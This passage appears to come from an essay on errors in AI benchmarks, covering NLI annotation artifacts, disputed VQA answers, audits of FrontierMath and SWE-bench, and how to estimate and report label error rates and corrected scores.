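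The 2019 paper on mitigating artifacts suggests that workers adopt these habits to save effort, but physicians showed similar habits, adapted to medical text, when they wrote the hypotheses for MedNLI, a dataset whose premises come from clinical notes. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that the physicians' entailed sentences replaced specific medical terms with more general ones. Their neutral sentences mentioned conditions that often accompany or cause the one in the premise. For contradictions, they used negatives or wrote that the patient was in good health.

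Language models don't get tired or rush to earn more, yet the sentences they write contain similar clues to the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4 and two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and classifiers that saw only those hypotheses again guessed the labels with high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so the language models seem to share patterns. Because the models were trained on human text, this evidence is not fully independent of how people write.

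All three kinds of writer were given a label and had to write a sentence to fit it. "Nobody is on the stage" is an easy way to contradict almost any sentence about a stage, whoever writes it. Given these results, I think most of the fault lies with the question the writers were asked. The builders could have collected pairs of sentences first and asked people to label them afterwards, but two sentences taken from ordinary text rarely contradict each other, so they would have needed a huge number of pairs.

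*HypoNLI* (2020) lists other remedies, such as encouraging workers to vary their wording, collecting data in several rounds, and filtering out examples that are too easy. Gururangan and colleagues filtered in this way, calling an example "hard" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong, and concluded from tests on the hard examples that the task was still unsolved in 2018. But Guo cites evidence that similar filters tend to keep text examples on which annotators agree less often. As with ImageNet-Hard, a low score on a hard subset may therefore be partly due to doubtful labels.

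### When ten people give different answers

VQA v2 is a set of questions about photographs. Ten annotators answered each question, and the official answer is the most common one. Guo calls that answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten gave it.

Crowd workers can give different answers without any of them making a mistake. If ten people are asked what colour a sofa is, four may write "blue", three "green" and three "teal", and all ten may have looked carefully. More training would make them agree only if it taught them an arbitrary rule, such as writing "blue" for teal.

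Ten votes also measure disagreement only roughly. An answer that 60% of people would give has a 17% chance of getting fewer than five votes out of ten, and an answer that 40% would give has a 37% chance of getting at least five.

Counting only the official answer as correct would reward models for predicting the crowd. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the questions, and the official answer has 40% support on the other half. Another person from the same crowd would match the official answers 70% of the time. A model that had learned which answer the crowd prefers could match every official answer without seeing anything in the pictures that the person had missed. ImageNet classifiers can raise their scores in much the same way by learning which of several correct labels is likely to be the recorded one.

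Disputed answers are also concentrated among the questions that models fail. Guo applied 27 failure screens to VQA v2, using six models that take both images and text. The curve Guo had fitted to ImageNet's wrong labels predicted the share of disputed answers among the remaining questions to within 1.6 points on average. The pattern did not hold for AdVQA, a set of questions designed to defeat models, which had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 although Guo expected more.

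### Mathematicians' mistakes

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, so its errors can't be blamed on untrained workers. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which a script checks against the key.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the results of a full audit by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which makes 42% in all:

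| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives an error rate of 7%, an estimate from the original release, and reports that the known errors still awaiting correction affect only 2% of problems. The post attributes the 7% to fatal ambiguities in the wording and to faults in the answer key or the checking script. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A subsequent human review produced the 42% figure.

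Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". As a hypothetical example, a problem might ask how many patterns of a certain kind exist without saying whether mirror images count as different. Two mathematicians could then reach different but defensible answers, and the script would accept only one.

Vetting probably missed so much because the only sure way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. A crowd worker can tell at a glance that a photograph shows a strawberry, but even a good mathematician can't spot a wrong answer that quickly. At ten hours each, solving 350 problems again would take about two years of full-time work, and few people in any one field can do it.

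Errors in the answer key are also hard to notice while models are weak, because a problem with a wrong key looks like one that is too difficult. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once. It guessed that further attempts by the same models would keep the total below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for those models. The audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in these tiers. Models had presumably solved some of the faulty problems anyway, but others that seemed too hard probably just had errors.

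Better models make such errors easier to find. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that tests of GPT-5.2 revealed faults in two problems for which some versions of the model should have received credit. On a set of about 48 problems, two are worth about four percentage points.

After the full correction of FrontierMath, scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed similar. We would expect this if models rarely match a wrong answer in the answer key. FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance. An error in the key therefore lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, but gives none an advantage. ImageNet's errors are different because a classifier can learn them from the training labels.

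### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the problems came from issues (bug reports and change requests) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that people then filtered them. A model reads the issue and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. These tests serve the same purpose as ImageNet's labels.

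OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, had created SWE-bench Verified because some tasks in the original SWE-bench were impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that many of the tests were still faulty. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected working solutions.

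The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are probably more common. The 82 problems with faulty tests make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, so faulty tests could account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

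According to The Decoder, some tests require a solution to match details of how the original programmer wrote theirs, or check functions that the task never mentions. Suppose the task is to make a calendar program accept dates with slashes. The original programmer added a function called "read_slash_date", and the test calls it by that name. Another programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail the test because they chose a different name.

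Unlike FrontierMath's errors, these faults can favour one model over another, because a model that has memorised the original code will use the expected name, while one that works out its own solution may fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but had withdrawn the recommendation by July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so roughly 220 of those would be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks came from real software projects,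 which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading.

OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, so a separate audit is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole benchmark. It estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which is lower than OpenAI's figure but still high. It also mentions tests that require the exact names used in the original code.

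Programmers who knew their projects wrote these tests. They were probably checking their own fixes and had no reason to allow for every other way of solving the problem. The fault came from reusing the tests to grade other people's solutions.

### What would have prevented each fault

A fault belongs to untrained workers if better-trained people would have avoided it while doing the same job. We can ask the same about a different question, or about checking the items again after people have started to use them:

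| Fault | Better-trained people | A different question | Checking again after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millipede labelled "centipede" | Yes | No | Yes, if the checker knows the difference |
| A tennis ball missing from the record of a whippet | No, they had nowhere to record it | Yes | Yes |
| Contradictions that contain "nobody" | No, physicians have such habits too | Yes, if writers don't start from a label | Partly, by filtering |
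| A sofa that is blue or teal | No | Yes, if several answers count | It reveals the dispute but can't settle it |
| A wrong answer in FrontierMath | No, experts wrote and vetted it | Probably not | Yes |
| A test that demands a particular name | No, programmers wrote it | Yes, if the task gives the name | Yes |

Inexperience matters most where labels require special knowledge. Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists rejected the animal labels on about 3.3% of all validation images, whereas roughly 12% have a wrong label by ReImageNet's count. Inexperience must have caused errors in other classes too, but it would have to explain most of those as well to be the main cause. It does not explain the labels that are missing because the builders recorded only one per image.

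For ImageNet, then, I would put more of the blame on the question than on the workers.

Building a benchmark in one pass is a separate fault, and specialists are no less prone to it than crowds. Some problems show up only when people label real pictures or models submit real solutions. A second pass can still miss faults. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected version of an earlier benchmark, but OpenAI found remaining faults by looking at the problems that models kept failing.

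### Where a crowd is good enough

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", that almost anyone can tell apart, so a crowd's answer is probably reliable. Other researchers collected about 50 human votes per image for its test set. Guo reports that the most common vote contradicts the recorded label on only 0.8% of the images, compared with 11.1% wrong labels in ImageNet, though the two figures come from different procedures.

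In such classes, a crowd is also cheaper than specialists. ImageNet's builders needed only two yes votes to be 97% confident that a picture showed a cat. At the 8 cents per image that Tsipras and colleagues paid each worker, two votes would cost 16 cents, compared with 74 cents for the wildlife specialists. The saving almost disappears in classes difficult enough to need nine votes, which would cost 72 cents.

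Language models may now be a cheaper alternative for easy labels. Volkov and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did better than crowd workers on several text classification tasks. But a benchmark needs labels that don't depend on the models it will test, and a crowd can provide them. Fifty votes from ordinary people also show which pictures are ambiguous, which a single specialist's label can't.

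## What evaluators should check and report

Suppose a company wants to announce that its new classifier recognises objects better than last year's because it scores half a point higher on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing that the company could use to check this conclusion:

1. State exactly what the score is supposed to show.
2. List what would have to be true for that to follow.
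3. Look for evidence for and against each item on the list.
4. Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence, then go through the steps again.

The company's conclusion holds only if, among other things, the lead isn't luck and doesn't come from matching wrong labels. On 50,000 images, a half-point lead is unlikely to be luck. If both models learned in the same way, corrected labels would probably leave them in the same order, as they did for all 12 such pairs in Volkov and colleagues' tests. If the old model learned from captioned web images and the new one from ImageNet's labels, the order could reverse. Even if both conditions hold, the company could claim only that the new model is better on photographs like ImageNet's, and couldn't promise customers the same error rate on their own pictures.

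Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that the procedure is demanding, and it sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. A company could also make its claim true but useless by narrowing it to something like "our model matches more of ImageNet's labels". But writing down the claim takes little effort, and it shows which other checks are worth doing. An evaluator who claims that one model is better than another has to know whether label errors favour one of them. Claiming that a model is right 91% of the time also requires knowing how many labels are wrong.

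### How many labels to check

Nobody has to relabel a whole benchmark to estimate its error rate. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and someone checks *n* images chosen at random, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

If evaluators check 400 images and find that 12% of the labels are wrong, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 3.2 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 1,600 images. Northcutt and colleagues' expert reviewers spent 67 seconds on each image, so one person could check 400 in about seven and a half hours. The images have to be a random sample, not just the ones that software flags, because the software in that study missed most of the wrong labels.

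The formula accounts for sampling error but not for the checker's mistakes. If a checker catches a share *s* of the wrong labels and never rejects a correct one, the true error rate is the observed rate divided by *s*. Guo's volunteer caught 10 of 14 labels already known to be wrong and rejected no correct ones. The volunteer rejected 41% of the labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, so the estimated true error rate there is 0.41 ÷ (10/14), or 57%. With only 14 known errors, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 90%, so evaluators should include many more images with known answers in their audits.

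A sample of 400 images is too small to show which models benefit from the errors. It would contain about 48 wrong labels, so an estimate of the share that a model repeats would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Finding 400 wrong labels would take a sample of about 3,300 images.

### Which scores to report

Guo recommends that developers report accuracy on corrected labels next to the original score. The original is still useful because, as Volkov and colleagues point out, their corrected scores aren't comparable with a decade of single-label results.

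Evaluators should also say how they computed a corrected score. Guo scored the best of 103 models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts both the old label and the new ones. Strict scoring accepts only the new labels and leaves out images that show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Scoring rule | Before correction | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
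| Lenient | 62.5% | 70.5% | 8.0 |
| Strict | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 |

Lenient scoring can only raise a model's score, because it still counts matches to wrong labels as correct. Strict scoring is better for supporting a claim that a model recognises objects. If a developer reports "corrected accuracy" without naming the scoring rule, the term could refer to either.

Evaluators should also report separately how often a model repeats labels that relabelling has shown to be wrong. Images with such labels are too few to change most overall scores much, but they help show whether a model has learned the benchmark's mistakes. On ImageNet, a good choice would be the 3,008 images whose labels both ReaL and ReImageNet reject, since the two disagree about so many others. This rate is most informative for models with similar overall scores. A high rate alone doesn't prove that a model learned the errors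 from the training labels.

Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for dogs, other animals and inanimate objects, because the labels for objects are less noisy and ambiguous. They also recommend reporting multi-label accuracy, although in 2020 they found that top-1 accuracy predicted it almost perfectly. They warned that this relationship might not last, and corrected labels have since changed the ranking of some models trained in different ways.

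Reporting several scores gives developers more chances to advertise the most flattering one, so they should choose the main score before they run the test. Volkov and colleagues add that a cleaner benchmark may give people too much confidence in the results, since correcting the labels on photographs from 2012 doesn't make them any more like the ones people take now.

### Testing a filter on relabelled images

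Benchmark builders who keep only the images that models get wrong risk collecting wrong labels. Guo recommends that they first apply the same filter to a set that people have already relabelled, and report how many of the remaining labels are wrong. A planned tool, ScreenAudit, would do this with ImageNet's validation images. It would also predict the label error rate in a new filtered set from the share of images the filter keeps and a rough estimate of the error rate before filtering.

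The prediction has a margin of error of 4 points either way, which covered 90% of the filters Guo tried on ImageNet's validation images. It was off by 0.1 points for the filter behind ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images that four models fail. But it was off by 36 points for ImageNet-A's filter and by an average of 10 points for ImageNet-V2, so it shouldn't replace checking the new images.

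Even an exact error rate measured on ImageNet may not hold for a benchmark built from it. When Guo applied ImageNet-Hard's filter to the validation set, 54% of the images that passed had a wrong label. In the ImageNet half of the released benchmark, 32% of the images have no correct answer. The builders had removed many doubtful images by hand, which probably explains part of the difference. Applying the filter to relabelled images can warn builders of a problem, but to measure it they have to check a random sample of the images they plan to release.

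A benchmark can stay hard after it has been checked. Guo filtered ImageNet-V2 in this way, and models not used in the filtering scored 23% on the remaining images and 45% on the 265 of them with verified labels.

### Answers that other people can correct

Volkov and colleagues want researchers to stop treating a benchmark as finished once they publish it. They have released their labels and class definitions with a tool that lets anyone suggest corrections. Guo similarly asks the maintainers of filtered benchmarks to publish corrected answers, or several answers per image where more than one is right.

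A score loses its meaning if a benchmark's answer key keeps changing. Maintainers can number each version, as Epoch AI did with the second version of FrontierMath. If developers also publish their models' answers to every item, anyone can score old models on the new version without running them again.

Label corrections can be biased because the people most likely to suggest them are those whose models lost points. If a team checks its own model's mistakes on ImageNet and persuades the maintainers to accept 100 of the model's answers, the model's score rises by 0.2 points, while equally good answers from a rival model still count as wrong. Maintainers could reduce this bias by reviewing every model's answer to a challenged image and by checking some images that nobody has challenged.

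It also helps if reviewers don't know whose answers they are judging. When Shankar and colleagues reviewed labels after testing themselves, they didn't let participants look up their own answers, and they mixed in answers from models.

### Asking people to judge the models' answers

An evaluator could also ignore the recorded labels and ask people whether a model's answers are right. Tsipras and colleagues did this in two ways. They measured how often workers agreed that an image contained the class the model had predicted, which gives a model credit for naming any object in the picture. They also measured how often the model's answer matched the workers' choice of main object. This second measure gives a model no credit for having learned that ImageNet tends to record the helmet and not the uniform.

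More accurate models did better on both measures, and they improved faster than their top-1 accuracy alone would explain. Workers also found these models' mistakes more plausible. By 2020, workers accepted the best models' answers almost as often as they accepted ImageNet's own labels, although even the best of these models matched those labels only about 85% of the time.

This is a good sign about the models, but it leaves untrained judges of little use for measuring further progress. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that such judges may be unable to tell whether a model has become more accurate by recognising objects better or by fitting ImageNet more closely.

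As an invented example, suppose a set of photographs contains only Lhasas and Tibetan terriers. Workers accept a breed name 90% of the time when it is right, and 80% of the time when the dog is the other breed. A model that always knows the breed would have 90% of its answers accepted, and a model that guesses at random would have 85%. The two models differ by 50 points in accuracy but only 5 points in acceptance, so a one-point gain in accuracy would raise acceptance by only 0.1 points.

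Asking workers to choose the main label doesn't help when they can't tell two breeds apart. Their answers are then guesses, and even a model that always identifies the breed correctly will match them only half the time. Crowds can still identify blatant mistakes, but to measure progress on similar classes, evaluators need people who can tell those classes apart.

### What "better than humans" means

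The best-known human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators learn the classes and give five answers per image, as the models did. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, got about 6.8% of the first annotator's images wrong and 5.8% of the second's. It had therefore beaten the second annotator, but not the first, before claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared in early 2015.

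Shankar and colleagues later tested five people, all of them authors of the paper. They practised on other ImageNet images, wrote a guide to the classes, and could look at 100 example pictures of each class during the test. Each of them then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2, which took a median of 36 hours. They gave one answer per image, and any correct label counted. The table shows three of the five people and two models, including FixRes, the best model in the study:

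| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNet-V2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

With all of ImageNet's classes taken together, the best model in 2020 beat Person A and lost to Person E. All five people tested beat it on inanimate objects. Nine of the ten images that every person got wrong showed dogs, and the tenth showed a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects. So how well people compare with models on ImageNet depends partly on its builders' decision to include so many dog breeds.

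The comparison also depends on the labels. The reviewers had previously judged only answers given by models, so a correct answer that only a person had thought of would have counted as wrong. To fix this, the five participants reviewed the answers afterwards, but they were then marking a test they had taken themselves. If their guide described a breed incorrectly, they could all make the same mistake and then mark it as correct.

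Three of the five had also seen the test images during the earlier labelling, though they stayed away from the data for six months afterward. This probably didn't decide the result, because Person E scored highest without having seen the images before.

People look much worse when they are scored on ImageNet's recorded labels. The workers in Tsipras and colleagues' study matched those labels on only about 80% of images, fewer than the study's best classifier, but they weren't trying to guess which object the recorded label referred to.

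In 2022, the classifier that Vasudevan and colleagues tested scored 97.9% on corrected multi-label answers, compared with Person E's 97.3%. This doesn't show that the classifier was more accurate than people, because Person E's 95% confidence interval runs from 96.0% to 98.2%, the scores cover different numbers of images, and the 2022 review favoured the model. Anyone who claims that a model is better than humans should say who the humans were, how much they practised, which classes the test covered and who decided which answers were right.

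### More images or more votes per image?

Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Don't Label Twice* that evaluators who want to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget should usually label as many items as possible, once each. Much of the advice above instead involves spending more on each label.

Their argument is about tests with two possible answers. Suppose each worker is right with probability *q*, which is above one half, and the better model's true lead is ε. Some of the better model's correct answers will then count as wrong, and its average lead on the test shrinks to (2*q* − 1)ε. A majority vote of *m* workers raises the probability of a correct label to *M<sub>m</sub>*(*q*), but the same budget then covers only one *m*th as many items. The sampling error is therefore about √*m* times as large, and voting is worthwhile only if

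$$\frac{2M_m(q)-1}{2q-1} > \sqrt{m}$$

If workers are right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time. The better model's lead grows by a factor of 1.32, but the sampling error grows by a factor of 1.73. With three voters, the lead never grows by more than a factor of 1.5, however accurate the workers are.

This argument is simplified. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets with a more exact method, and a computer search through nearly five billion combinations found no exception for smaller budgets.

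The result can fail when label errors favour the worse model. Let the better model alone be right on 8% of items and the worse model alone on 4%, which is a true lead of 4 points. If *q<sub>b</sub>* and *q<sub>w</sub>* are the chances that a worker is right on these two groups of items, the better model's average lead on the test, in points, is

$$8\,(2q_b - 1) - 4\,(2q_w - 1)$$

Here are three invented cases:

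| Workers right where only the better model is right | Workers right where only the worse model is right | Lead with one label per item | Lead with a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 95% | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 95% | −6.8 | −10.4 |

In the first row, Dorner and Hardt's advice is right, because nine votes make the lead 1.6 times as large but triple the sampling error. In the second row, single labels put the worse model ahead, and adding items would only make that wrong result more certain. Nine votes put the better model ahead. In the third row, most workers share a mistake, as they might with Tibetan terriers labelled "Lhasa", so voting makes the result worse.

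Dorner and Hardt say it is unusual for labelling errors to favour the worse model. But they define the correct label as the one a majority of all possible crowd workers would choose, so if most workers think a Tibetan terrier is a Lhasa, "Lhasa" counts as correct. Their theorem therefore shows how to find the model that agrees better with the crowd, which may not be the one that recognises dogs better.

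The advice to label more items once, rather than fewer items repeatedly, assumes that new items are cheap. This is true of photographs, but a new research-level mathematics problem can cost far more than rechecking an old one. The advice also applies only to comparing models. Single labels are a poor basis for claims about accuracy, because a perfect model would score only about 80% if 80% of the labels were right.

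Training is a different case. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits after adding errors to the labels. The more common the errors were, the more valuable it was to collect extra labels for the same images rather than add new images.

For a new benchmark of photographs, an evaluator could spend most of the budget on collecting one label per image for many images and set aside enough for experts to check a random sample. If the experts find that one of two models being compared repeats the wrong labels much more often than the other, collecting more labels in the same way won't make the comparison fair.
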